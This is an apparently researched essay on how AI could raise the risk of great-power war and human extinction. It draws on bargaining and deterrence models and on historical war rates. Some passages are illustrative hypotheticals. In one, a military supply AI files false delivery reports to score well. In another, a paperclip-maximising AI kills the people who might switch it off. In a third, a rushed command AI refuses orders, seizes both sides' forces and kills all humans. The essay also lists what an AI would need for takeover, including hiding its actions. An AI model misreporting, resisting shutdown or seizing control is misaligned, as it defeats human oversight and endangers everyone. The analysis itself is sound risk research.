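# AI-enabled great-power war and human extinction: how much risk it adds and how it overlaps with misalignment

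## What counts as AI-enabled war, misalignment and extinction

A great-power war is a war between states with the largest armed forces and worldwide interests, such as the United States, China and Russia. Artificial intelligence (AI) could make such a war more likely, faster or deadlier, and a war that it changes in any of these ways is AI-enabled. Researchers who study human extinction worry that an AI-enabled great-power war could kill everyone. They also worry that it could push governments into relying on AI systems that nobody can control, and that those systems could then kill everyone.

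Research on misaligned AI, meaning AI systems that pursue aims their developers or operators did not want, overlaps with research on AI-enabled war. Both fields have produced probabilities of disaster. Combining these probabilities requires knowing what kind of disaster each one refers to and whether some futures are counted in both.

### Extinction, existential catastrophe and mass death

Extinction is the death of every human being. An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects, which includes many outcomes that leave people alive. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) includes irrecoverable collapse and some dystopias under existential risk. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) adds permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses any real influence over its long-term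 course but may remain alive and materially well off.

A war that killed two billion people and left the rest to rebuild would be an unprecedented horror, but it would be neither an extinction nor an existential catastrophe. Disasters of that size are usually called "global catastrophes", a term that ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins note has no single precise definition.

Human extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, so the probability of extinction can't be higher than the probability of existential catastrophe, but it can be far lower. Mass death and existential catastrophe overlap, but either can happen without the other. Billions could die and civilisation recover, or humanity could lose control of its future to machines with almost no deaths. Someone who reads a 5% chance of existential catastrophe as a 5% chance of extinction has probably overstated the risk of extinction, and can't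 tell from that figure by how much.

Killing nearly everyone is also further from extinction than it sounds. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, calculates that a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A model in which a war kills 99% of people leaves some 80 million survivors, so it is weak evidence for extinction unless it comes with an account of what happens to them. Sienicki and Sienicki ask for an explanation of why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail among people who live in very different places and circumstances.

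Public debate mostly ignores the distinction between extinction and lesser catastrophes. Insiders give figures for "p(doom)", a best guess at the probability that AI causes a doomsday, but Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some of them mean literal extinction while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. The article reports that Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, puts the figure at 99.99%, and that Yann LeCun, a prominent AI scientist, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Even if LeCun is right, his comparison doesn't settle how likely extinction is, because a nuclear holocaust might leave hundreds of millions of people alive. Even "omnicide", as *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) uses the word, means the killing of all *or almost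 all* humans.

### AI as cause, tool and prize

AI can be a cause of war. In an early version of this idea, described by the World Economic Forum (2018), a RAND paper argued that computers might upset the basic rules of nuclear deterrence and lead humans into devastating decisions. Deterrence depends on second-strike capability, a state's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. A government that believed a rival's AI was about to locate its hidden missiles might fire them while it still could.

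AI can also be a tool in a war that would have begun without it. In a war over a disputed island, for example, commanders might use AI to choose targets, fly drones or break into enemy networks.

States may also fight over AI itself. If leaders come to believe that the state with the most capable AI will dominate the others, chip factories and data centres become worth going to war over. The state that is behind then has a motive for preventive war, a war started now because the attacker expects to be weaker later.

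AI's role determines what to compare the war with. If AI is only a tool, the war would have happened anyway, so the comparison is with the same war fought without AI, and AI added only the extra destruction. If AI caused the war, the comparison is with no war, and AI added all of the danger. Real cases would be less clear-cut. In one scenario by Critch and Tsimerman, states write their "red lines" into the software of huge drone fleets. A small border violation triggers an automatic counterattack, which crosses a deeper red line on the other side, and the exchange grows into a global war that kills almost all humans. The drones are a tool in this scenario, but their rules are also a large part of the cause. Critch and Tsimerman present the scenario as possible and don't assign it a probability.

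### The chain from war to extinction

For a war to cause extinction directly, it has to start, then grow into a global catastrophe, and the catastrophe then has to kill everyone. That gives a product:

P(extinction through war) = P(war) × P(global catastrophe given war) × P(extinction given that catastrophe)

The formula is a special case of one that *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) uses for any extinction risk. The paper describes three layers of defence: prevention stops a disaster from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience keeps some people alive if it does. Its formula, p = c × g × e, multiplies the chances that a disaster gets through each layer. Because each probability is conditional on the steps before it, the steps don't have to be independent. The last term must therefore be the chance of extinction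 after the kind of catastrophe a great-power war would produce, rather than an average over pandemics and asteroid strikes.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of a great-power war over some period is 20%, the chance that it becomes a global catastrophe is 10%, and the chance that such a catastrophe kills everyone is 1%. The chance of a war that becomes a global catastrophe is then 2%, while the chance of extinction through war is 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000. Mistaking the first figure for the second would overstate the extinction risk a hundredfold. If AI doubled all three factors, extinction through war would become eight times as likely, at 1 in 625. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that halving any one factor also halves the overall risk, so it makes sense for prevention to focus on the factor that is easiest to halve.

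AI could push each factor either way.

The probability of war rises if AI makes governments fear a surprise attack, or if governments use it to automate their first response. It falls if AI helps leaders judge more accurately what a rival is doing, so that fewer wars start by mistake.

P(global catastrophe given war) depends heavily on whether people have time to stop an escalation. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues warn that very fast cascades leave little opportunity to respond, and that automation creates larger systems with no human in the loop. On the other hand, precise weapons might spare cities, and a battle between drones kills fewer soldiers. The governments in the red-lines scenario promote drone warfare for these reasons. But leaders who expect few casualties may be more willing to start a war, so the same technology could lower P(global catastrophe given war) while raising P(war).

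P(extinction given that catastrophe) depends mostly on what happens to remote survivors. The review *No Place to Hide?* found no place on Earth resilient to every kind of global catastrophe it examined, though Australia was resilient to the widest range. Isolation, self-sufficiency in food and good government helped most often. AI might help survivors farm and rebuild if enough electricity and computing equipment remain after the war. It could also make their position hopeless if it had helped someone design more dangerous pathogens, or if weapons kept fighting without their commanders, as the drones do in the red-lines scenario while the populations behind them die out.

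The chain also leaves out how directly a war must cause extinction. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe two nuclear wars that both end in extinction. One begins with a false alarm and causes a nuclear winter, in which smoke darkens and cools the climate for a long time and humanity dies out. The other grows out of a conventional war. People survive it, but civilisation never recovers, and much later humanity is wiped out by some other disaster that it could once have handled easily. The chain fits the first case well, but whether the second extinction happened "through war" depends on what one means by a cause.

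### Misalignment, takeover and loss of control

A misaligned AI system pursues aims that its developers or operators did not want. Suppose an army tells an AI supply system to keep ammunition flowing to the front and scores it on its delivery reports. If the system files false reports because they score as well as real deliveries, it is misaligned. This failure falls short of extinction, as most misalignment presumably would.

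In an AI takeover, misaligned AI systems take decisive power over the world from humans. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) retells the standard illustration, a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In it, an AI far more intelligent than people has the goal of making as many paper clips as possible. It gets rid of people because they might switch it off, which would mean fewer paper clips.

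Loss of control is broader and covers any situation in which humans cannot limit, redirect or stop what an AI system does. The red-line drones are an example. They follow their instructions exactly and have no goal of taking over the world, but leaders who want to recall them struggle to do so, partly for technical reasons and partly because backing down looks weak.

A takeover does not automatically mean extinction. Vermeer argues that an AI would need four things to wipe out humanity: the objective of doing so, control over the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to persuade humans to help and to hide its actions, and the capacity to keep going without human support. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* answers that an AI which has escaped control need not hurry and would have billions of years to carry out its plans. This is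 a good reply to the argument that the last isolated communities would be hard to hunt down quickly. It is a weaker reply to the requirement of an objective, because unlimited time matters only if the AI's aims lead it to kill people or destroy what they need. P(extinction given takeover) therefore has to be argued for separately, as does P(extinction given catastrophe) in the case of war.

An AI catastrophe also doesn't have to involve a takeover. Kasirzadeh distinguishes sudden catastrophes from "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller harms from AI wear down institutions until a shock makes them collapse with no recovery. A great-power war could be the shock that triggers such a collapse.

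### One catastrophe under two headings

In one hypothetical case, two nuclear-armed states are at war and one is losing. Its engineers have an AI system that can command armed forces. In peacetime they would have tested it for another two years and found a serious flaw, but the general staff deploys it within a month. The system wins the campaign and then stops accepting orders. It takes control of both sides' forces and, over the following years, kills every human being.

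The proximate cause of a catastrophe is the last cause in the chain. In the story, this is the AI, because it does the killing. A but-for cause is one without which the catastrophe would not have happened. The story has at least two, the war and the misalignment, because the engineers would have found the flaw in peacetime and an aligned system would have handed back command.

A risk factor raises the probability of a catastrophe without directly causing it. Calling something a risk factor is a claim about many possible futures, so it is weaker than but-for causation, the claim that a particular catastrophe would not have happened without it. War would be a risk factor for takeover if haste made dangerous flaws more common on average, even if the flaw behind a particular takeover would have slipped through two years of testing anyway.

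Sorting futures by whether they contain a great-power war and whether they contain an AI takeover gives four cells:

| | No AI takeover | AI takeover |
|---|---|---|
| **No great-power war** | Humanity faces only other dangers, such as pandemics or asteroids | Misaligned AI takes power in peacetime |
| **Great-power war** | States fight, perhaps with AI that does what its commanders want | Mixed scenario: both happen, as in the story |

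Every future belongs in exactly one cell, and each cell includes some futures in which humanity survives and some in which it does not. The usual headings overlap. "Extinction risk from war" naturally covers the whole bottom row, and "extinction risk from misaligned AI" covers the whole right-hand column. The story is in the cell where the two cross, so a war specialist and an AI specialist could each count it in good faith.

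Existing classifications separate AI-enabled war from misalignment. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* puts an extinction-level war waged with aligned AI under "misuse" and a takeover by power-seeking, misaligned AI under "accident". ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins likewise list AI-assisted warfare and loss of control as separate pathways. These classifications are less clear about a flawed system that generals rushed into battle, which fits both categories.

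The mixed cell needs an attribution rule to decide which heading a mixed scenario counts under. The 2021 *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* built one into its definition of war, which required AI to be a but-for cause and deliberate human action to be the proximate cause. The story would fail the second requirement. Critch and Tsimerman instead ask whether an intent to kill lay behind the deaths and, if so, whether it belonged to states, institutions, individuals or AI. They check these categories in that order and put the scenario in the first one that fits. Since the states in the story were already trying to kill each other's soldiers, it would plausibly count as killing by states. If Critch and Tsimerman had put AI first, the same deaths would count as killing by AI. Both rules are workable ways to sort scenarios, but neither is evidence about where the danger comes from.

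Part of the interest in AI as a risk factor, rather than a direct cause of extinction, goes back to *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022). The paper argues that AI well short of human level could magnify existing dangers. On its account, AI unsettles the balance between states, and the resulting rivalry can become an arms race. The race tempts developers to cut corners on safety, which makes a later misaligned AI more likely, and it draws money and attention away from other threats. The rivalry can also lead to a great-power war, which gives states reasons to develop or use nuclear and biological weapons.

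Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen drew these links as a diagram and judged relations between states especially important, because tension there affects five of their six sources of existential risk. Their position paper gives no probabilities. They counted links without measuring the strength of any of them, largely set aside the ways AI might reduce risk, and called their own ranking speculative. Their definition of existential risk also includes permanent dystopias, so nothing in the diagram is specifically about extinction. But the diagram does show rivalry between states as a cause of both nuclear war and misaligned AI. If that is right, the two risks will tend to rise together.

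## Bargaining and deterrence models of how AI could start a great-power war

The risk of extinction from war depends first on the probability that a war starts. Many political scientists study this probability by treating war as a failed negotiation. The approach owes much to the American political scientist James Fearon, whose article *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) starts from the puzzle that wars keep happening even though they are destructive and both sides would do better by agreeing to the likely result without fighting.

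### Why states fight when a bargain would be cheaper

In Fearon's simplest example, two states have $100 to divide. They can agree on a split or go to war, which costs each state $20 and gives each a 50% chance of taking the whole $100. War is worth $30 to each side on average ($50 less the $20 cost), so any split that gives each side more than $30 is better for both than fighting.

More generally, let p be the probability that state A would win a war against state B, and let cA and cB be each side's cost of war as a share of what they are arguing over. If A's share in a peaceful settlement is x, and both sides value a gamble at its average payoff, they both prefer the settlement to war whenever

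p − cA < x < p + cB

The values of x between these two ends are the bargaining range. Its width is cA + cB, so a more damaging war leaves more room for a deal. This is one reason nuclear weapons might keep the peace.

The result requires that the states can divide whatever is at stake. States can compensate each other for a concession on one issue with money or with a concession on another, even when the stake itself, such as a monopoly on advanced AI, may look impossible to divide. Fearon therefore doubts that indivisible stakes explain many wars. He also sets aside wars caused by irrational leaders or by leaders who let their soldiers and citizens bear the harm and expense, though he thinks both matter in practice.

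That leaves two obstacles to a deal. The first is private information. A government knows more than its rival about its own forces and how hard it would fight, and it often has reason to mislead the rival about both. If each state in the $100 example is certain that it would win, each values war at $80, and no split can satisfy them. Talking may not help, because a rival may not believe what it hears and disclosure can weaken the state that makes it. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Fearon writes, the Russians had no reason to believe Japan's leaders about how good Japan's forces were, and explaining how Japan planned to win might have made winning harder. AI probably makes this problem worse. A satellite can count tanks but can't measure the quality of a military AI system, and a government that demonstrates a cyberweapon shows its rival what to repair.

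The second obstacle, a commitment problem, can cause war even when neither side is hiding anything. Both states know of a deal they would prefer to fighting, but one of them will have good reason to break it later, and no world government exists to enforce it. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both obstacles to a race for superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task, and judges commitment problems the greater danger. This is plausible when one state has a very large AI lead, because telling its rival the truth about that lead would only confirm the rival's fears.

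### When a declining state attacks

Fearon's model of preventive war shows how large a shift in power has to be before a commitment problem leads to an attack. Suppose one state is rising, perhaps because it leads in AI, and the other is declining. In each period, they divide something worth 1, such as influence over a region. The rising state makes a demand, and the declining state either accepts it or fights. The winner of a war takes everything from then on.

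The rising state would win with probability q1 if war came now and q2 if it came in any later period. The states value a payoff next period at d times the same payoff today, where the discount factor d is between 0 and 1. The declining state's cost of war is c, in units of one period's stakes.

Receiving 1 in every period for ever is worth 1 + d + d² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − d). For the declining state, war now is therefore worth

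W1 = (1 − q1)/(1 − d) − c

and war after the shift is worth

W2 = (1 − q2)/(1 − d) − c

Once the rising state has grown stronger, it has no reason to leave its rival with anything more than W2. It might like to promise today that it will be more generous than that, but its rival would have no reason to believe the promise. The most that it can credibly offer is everything in the first period, which is worth 1. Accepting peace is therefore worth at most 1 + d × W2 to the declining state, which attacks if W1 is larger. Writing out W1 and W2 and simplifying gives Fearon's condition for preventive war:

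d × q2 − q1 > (1 − d)² × c

For illustration, suppose d = 0.9, c = 2 and q1 = 0.5. War now is worth 5 − 2 = 3 to the declining state. If q2 is 0.6, war later is worth 2, so peace is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, and the declining state attacks. The condition is met, since 0.54 − 0.5 = 0.04, which is more than 0.02. If q2 is only 0.55, peace can be worth up to 3.25, more than the 3 from war now, so the states avoid war. The condition then fails, since the left-hand side is −0.005, which is below 0.02.

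The declining state in this model attacks because it expects a bad peace, in which it has to give way on one issue after another, not because it expects an invasion. Fearon sees something similar in 1914, when German and Austrian leaders feared what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans and Russia could not credibly promise restraint. He thinks this fear made German leaders much more willing to risk war, though he doesn't think it caused the First World War by itself.

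An expected AI lead enters the model as a change in q2. If a government believes that its rival will soon have artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of tasks, it may expect the rival's chances in a future war to jump. Powell (2006) argues that large, rapid shifts in power underlie preventive wars, pre-emptive attacks and some wars over strategic territory. The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. In the worked example, if the rising state's chances go from 0.5 to 0.6 in two equal steps instead of one, neither step provokes an attack, because the declining state still has some bargaining power after the first.

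The cost of war matters even more. The declining state can always take all of the first period's stakes and give up everything after that, which is worth 1. War now is worth 5 − c, so attacking can't be rational if c is 4 or more, even if the AI lead would give the rising state complete dominance. (The short condition fails at this extreme because the rising state can't demand more than everything.) A nuclear war that destroyed both countries' cities would presumably cost far more than four periods of influence over a region.

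A rational government would start a preventive war against a nuclear power only if it expected the war to stay limited, or if it thought the stakes were close to national survival, which would make even terrible losses look smaller by comparison. People who want to win the AI race tend to describe the stakes as that high. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) points out that the usual case for an American race to superintelligence assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. A rival that shares these assumptions has a strong reason to attack before the race is over.

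### Uncertainty about the lead

No government can know q2 in advance. In Fearon's model, a declining state that values gambles at their average payoff acts on the probability-weighted average of the q2 values it considers possible. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival's AI project will raise q2 to 0.7 and a 50% chance that the project will change nothing. The average is 0.6, and it attacks. If it puts the chance of the rise at only 25%, the average is 0.55 and it doesn't attack. The threshold is about 39%, so in this example a government could start a war over an AI lead that it thought would probably never arrive. Even if the lead would mean total subjection, the declining state would have to think the lead at least 26% likely before it attacked.

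The model also gives the declining state only one good moment to attack. Real governments can wait and gather intelligence, and uncertainty is a good reason to do so unless they think their chance is about to disappear. But a rival's statements won't tell them much, because a state that is ahead may understate its strength to avoid attack, and a state that is behind may overstate its strength to get better terms.

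Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks this period of ambiguity is the most dangerous part of the race. In her chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection published by RAND, she argues that a faster and more transparent race could be safer because states would spend less time guessing about each other. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argues in the same collection that the speed of the race is itself the danger. In Fearon's terms, Kreps is worried about private information, and a faster race would shorten the time in which it can do damage. But it would also compress the shift in power into fewer periods, which makes the commitment problem worse. Her conclusion depends heavily on transparency, which competitors may not provide if they gain from secrecy.

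### First strikes and second-strike capability

A state might also attack because whoever strikes first is more likely to win. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would each most prefer to shoot the other in the back. With no sheriff to enforce a truce, neither can trust the other to keep one.

In the $100 example, the bargaining range runs from $30 to $70 when it makes no difference who attacks first. If attacking first raises either side's chance of winning to 60%, each side needs at least $40 to be content with peace, and the range shrinks to between $40 and $60. At 75%, each needs at least $55, and $100 isn't enough to satisfy both. Let f be A's chance of winning if it strikes first and s its chance if B does. No peaceful division is then stable when

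f − s > cA + cB

Fearon doubts that this extreme case has caused many wars. European leaders greatly overrated the advantage of attacking first in July 1914, but he finds no sign that even they thought one side would want to attack under any settlement. He thinks it more plausible that a first-strike advantage narrows the bargaining range and so makes other problems, such as private information, more likely to lead to war.

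Between nuclear powers, the advantage of striking first depends mainly on the other side's second-strike capability, which is its ability to retaliate after an attack. A state with submarines at sea and missiles on trucks can expect some of them to survive any attack. AI could make this less certain by combining satellite images, radar, sonar and intercepted signals to find hidden launchers, and by directing weapons to them before they move. It could also help an attacker break into the computer networks that carry launch orders.

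In a crisis, a government that doubted whether its forces would survive could launch early, or it could disperse them by sending its submarines to sea, its mobile missiles into the countryside and its bombers into the air. Dispersal is much safer, but a rival could easily mistake it for preparation for an attack, and it might give more people control of the weapons. If the rival then dispersed its own forces, each government would take the other's actions as confirmation of its fears. This could happen even if AI couldn't find the submarines. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, stresses in his chapter of the collection that leaders act on what they believe about a technology, whether or not they are right.

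In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that even with AGI, a state is unlikely to be able to reliably disarm a nuclear rival in a first strike. The attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile missiles, bombers and buried stockpiles at almost the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right without a realistic rehearsal, so even a very capable AI would struggle to estimate the odds of success. Fearon draws on Edward Geist's argument in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* that some of the necessary calculations may be intractable for any computer.

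The defender can also make the attacker's task harder by building decoys, moving its forces at random and disconnecting its command systems from outside networks. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, a large country could put its missile submarines in its lakes, where enemy submarine hunters couldn't reach them. Fearon is even more sceptical about a perfect missile defence, partly because a desperate state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's territory ahead of time.

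AI might help the defender by improving its warning systems. Better warning would mean fewer false alarms and would give mobile forces time to scatter before an attack arrived, which would reduce the advantage of striking first. Kreps expects AGI to improve prediction and reduce misunderstandings between states. Leaders would have to trust the system to get that benefit, but a false report of an attack would be more dangerous if they trusted it.

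These replies are strong against a planned surprise attack, because a leader who isn't already in a crisis would want near-certainty before risking his country's cities. They are weaker once a war seems about to start. A leader who expects the enemy to attack anyway is comparing a first strike with being hit first, rather than with peace, so even a modest reduction in the damage might look worth having. Fearon accepts this, and thinks mutual fear in an intense crisis is a more likely danger than a premeditated strike, which he considers unlikely. He also warns that efforts to restore second-strike capability could set off a costly and risky arms race.

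He later argued that nuclear weapons turned great-power conflict from a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win, into an auction, in which the sides bid by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. North Korea has a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. If he is right, a state with an AI lead couldn't safely conquer a well-armed nuclear rival, and the lead would raise q2 in his 1995 model much less than many people assume. A government that understood this would have little reason for preventive war, but governments may not understand it or may not agree.

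### Deterring AI projects by threatening sabotage

If a sudden AI lead makes war attractive, states might try to stop anyone from getting one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a system called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), modelled on Cold War mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, any state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres. If every government expects this, none has much to gain from making the bid, and nobody has to carry out the threat.

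In terms of Fearon's model, sabotage is a way to stop q2 from rising with much smaller losses to the attacker than a war. This makes the threat of sabotage more believable, but it also makes attacks more tempting. Mueller notes that when an attacker has almost nothing to lose, even a tiny chance of success can make an attack worth trying. The attacker's losses stay small only if the victim doesn't retaliate, and a nuclear power might well retaliate if its most valuable industry had just been bombed.

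MAIM also requires each state to know roughly how far the others have got. This is harder than it was with nuclear weapons, because progress in AI is much harder to detect than a missile launch. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, call a similar arrangement "Threat of Sabotage" and think it stays stable only if rivals can both see and disrupt one another's projects. Security at the leading laboratories would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let in foreign governments. Barnett and Scher think projects are probably easy to see and disrupt today, because training a leading model takes many thousands of advanced chips, but they warn that this could change. A project that needed far fewer chips would be much easier to hide.

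Monitoring may not be equally difficult for both sides. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that China can probably follow American projects closely, because American companies and agencies are unlikely to have good enough security to prevent this. It also raises the possibility that Beijing could misjudge what it sees, since influential people in China appear more sceptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. China might then not recognise when to act on a threat of sabotage, and the threat would do little good.

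That moment is also hard to define. A government could draw its red line at a certain number of chips, at AI systems that carry out AI research on their own, or at a certain level of cyberattack capability. Companies can reach any of these gradually, and more efficient software can make a limit on chips meaningless. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* criticises MAIM, arguing that intelligence about AI progress is too unreliable, there is no obvious threshold for attacking, and the threat to attack isn't credible. If the line is unclear, developers don't know where to stop, and a nervous rival may decide that they have already crossed it.

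Threats against AI projects can be tied to clear lines. Brundage suggests first agreeing on precise safety and security standards, then checking compliance and responding to violations in steps, with export bans and sanctions well before any threat of force. This would answer much of the objection about red lines, but it would require the kind of agreement between rivals that MAIM was meant to do without.

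Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war under Threat of Sabotage as high, the same as under an American national project to dominate AI and higher than under today's light regulation. These ratings are judgements by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to advanced AI development, and nobody has tested them against data. The comparison is still reasonable, because threatening to attack a nuclear power's most important industry will cause some dangerous incidents even if it usually keeps the peace.

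The alternatives rely less on threats. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry harder to disable and prepare for new military threats, regardless of who wins the race. In Fearon's model, a rising state can also benefit from giving away some of the sources of its new strength if this prevents an attack, much as European powers once compensated one another with territory. Sharing AI technology might prevent an attack in the same way, but it would also spread any dangers the technology carries.

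### Preventive attack in an AI race

In 2025 RAND published several studies of whether the race for advanced AI could lead to a preventive attack. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) identify the variables that make preventive war tempting and apply them to three scenarios. They conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. Another version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reports the same pattern for "preventive attacks", a broader category than war because an attack such as a cyberattack on a data centre might not lead to war.

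Fearon's model suggests one explanation for the finding about monopolies, which may seem backwards because the state that is behind has more to fear. In the earlier example, a state with an even chance of winning today would never accept a war cost of 4 or more, but a state whose AI gave it an 80% chance could rationally accept any cost below 7 if it expected to lose enough by waiting. The monopolist could also hope that its AI would keep the cost down. The state that is behind, by contrast, would have to attack a nuclear power over a technology that might fall short of expectations.

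The risk of war depends heavily on whether leaders believe forecasts about AI. In his newsletter *Import AI 430*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) concludes from the RAND study that telling politicians how powerful AI may become could make war more likely. Withholding this information is hardly a good alternative, since they might then discover an AI lead suddenly, in the middle of a crisis.

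Mueller divides the path to war into two steps. AI must first give leaders a new reason to use force, and deterrence must then fail. Most discussion concentrates on the first step, but a government can also keep deterrence from failing by protecting its data centres, laboratories and power supply so that an attack looks unlikely to work, by threatening to retaliate, or by reassuring its rival enough to make peace more attractive.

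An attacker can get around defenses by looking for whatever is left unprotected, including individual researchers. Retaliation works poorly against covert sabotage because the victim may not know whom to punish. Mueller also notes that China might not want to attack. It could let American companies reach AGI first, copy or steal what they had learned, and try to put the technology to better use.

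In the United States, the idea has since moved closer to official policy debates. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Jacob Stokes raised the possibility of striking Chinese data centres if a surprise breakthrough put China on course to reach AGI first. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), describes the proposal as widely criticised and reckless, though its title leaves out Stokes's condition. The proposal is a think tank's and not a government decision, but a Chinese planner who read it would have one more reason to hide or defend those data centres.

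### From conditions to probabilities

The models show the conditions under which war becomes rational and which changes make those conditions easier to meet. A large, sudden AI lead or a belief that the war would bring few losses makes preventive war more attractive, while secure nuclear forces make it less so.

To turn these conditions into a probability of war, we would need to know how likely leaders are to hold beliefs that satisfy them. Nobody has measured q2 for the United States and China, and a small difference in it can change whether the model predicts war. With the numbers used earlier, the declining state attacks if q2 is 0.58 but not if it is 0.57. An analyst who guessed that q2 had a 10% chance of being above the threshold would get the same guess back as a 10% chance of war.

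*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a series of strategic interactions between the United States and China. The strategies any such model produces depend on the payoffs it assumes, and nobody can observe what either government would really give up to avoid losing the race. More elaborate mathematics doesn't remove this problem. Burdette and Demelash's "low" probability is also a judgement, based on reasoning through scenarios, and they give no number that could be used to estimate the risk of extinction from war.

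The models may also describe real leaders poorly. If private information about military strength often caused wars, rational leaders should treat a rival's toughness in a crisis as a sign that the rival is stronger than they had thought. Fearon wrote in 1995 that he knew of no clear case of this, though leaders did often revise their views of how willing a rival was to fight. He suspected that ordinary limits on human reasoning might explain more disagreements about military strength than private information does.

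These models treat AI as changing what governments expect from a war. Mueller sets aside the possibility that AI systems could take control of weapons on a large scale and start wars on their own, which he considers unlikely and avoidable in the near term. If that happened, two governments could agree on every issue between them and still find their forces at war.

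## Past great-power wars and AI in today's armed forces

History gives a rough yearly probability of war, which the bargaining models can't. *Only the Dead* (2019), political scientist Bear Braumoeller's book on whether war is in decline, uses a rate of about two wars between great powers per century for the centuries before 1900. That is about a 2% chance each year.

### Is the long peace more than luck?

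Rival great powers last fought each other directly in the Korean War, which ended in 1953. If the chance of a new war had stayed at 2% a year, the chance of avoiding one from 1953 to 2026 would be 0.98^73, or about 23%. The peace so far would then be lucky but not extraordinary. Researchers often call a result surprising if it had less than a 5% chance of happening, and the peace would have to last 148 years, until about 2101, to meet that standard.

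Two wars a century is a very small sample, so *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2018) uses all 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003 and caused at least 1,000 battle deaths. A new one began every 1.91 years on average, according to *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), though some gaps lasted as long as 18 years. Clauset, a computer scientist, built models in which the process that produces wars never changes. They fairly often generate stretches as calm as the decades after 1945, and they also generate stretches as violent as the 30 years that included both world wars. In Pacific Standard's *War May Be Closer Than We Think*, he concludes that it's too soon to tell whether the calm since 1945 reflects a real change, and that the peace would need to last at least another 100 years to become statistically unusual.

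This result is weaker than it may sound, because when wars are this rare, a real change in risk can easily go undetected. Suppose the yearly chance of great-power war fell from 2% to 0.4% after 1953. The probability of 73 years without one would then be about 75%, compared with 23% if nothing had changed. The peace since 1953 is therefore about three times as likely if the risk fell by that much, which is some evidence that the risk fell, but not a lot.

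Because wars are rare, Braumoeller also counted smaller clashes. He divided the number of clashes in which both sides fired by the number of pairs of countries able to fight each other. By this measure, the Cold War was more violent than any other period since 1800 except the world wars. The rate dropped only around the end of the twentieth century, he suspects because the Cold War ended. He also found no clear trend in how deadly wars are once they begin.

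But his data may hide a longer decline. They come from the Correlates of War project, which includes a state before 1920 only if Britain and France had senior diplomatic missions there. Its list for 1816 has 23 states, nearly all of them European, while a dataset with looser criteria has about 135. Europe had just finished the Napoleonic Wars and was unusually peaceful, so comparing it with the whole world in 1990 probably makes the past look calmer than it was.

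There are also reasons to expect fewer great-power wars that don't depend on how often such wars have happened. Nuclear weapons make a great-power war far more destructive. They don't prevent all fighting, since India and Pakistan fought a small war in 1999 and clashed again in May 2025, when Indian aircraft struck deep inside Pakistan. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, describes the 2025 conflict as escalating quickly, but neither side used a nuclear weapon in either conflict. Trade probably helps too. The political scientists Bruce Russett and John Oneal estimated that moving from very low to very high trade dependence cuts the risk of a fatal dispute between two countries by about a third. That effect is too small to explain the peace between great powers by itself, and world trade was at a record high shortly before war broke out in 1914. Democracies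 seldom fight each other, but this can't explain why the United States and the Soviet Union never went to war with each other.

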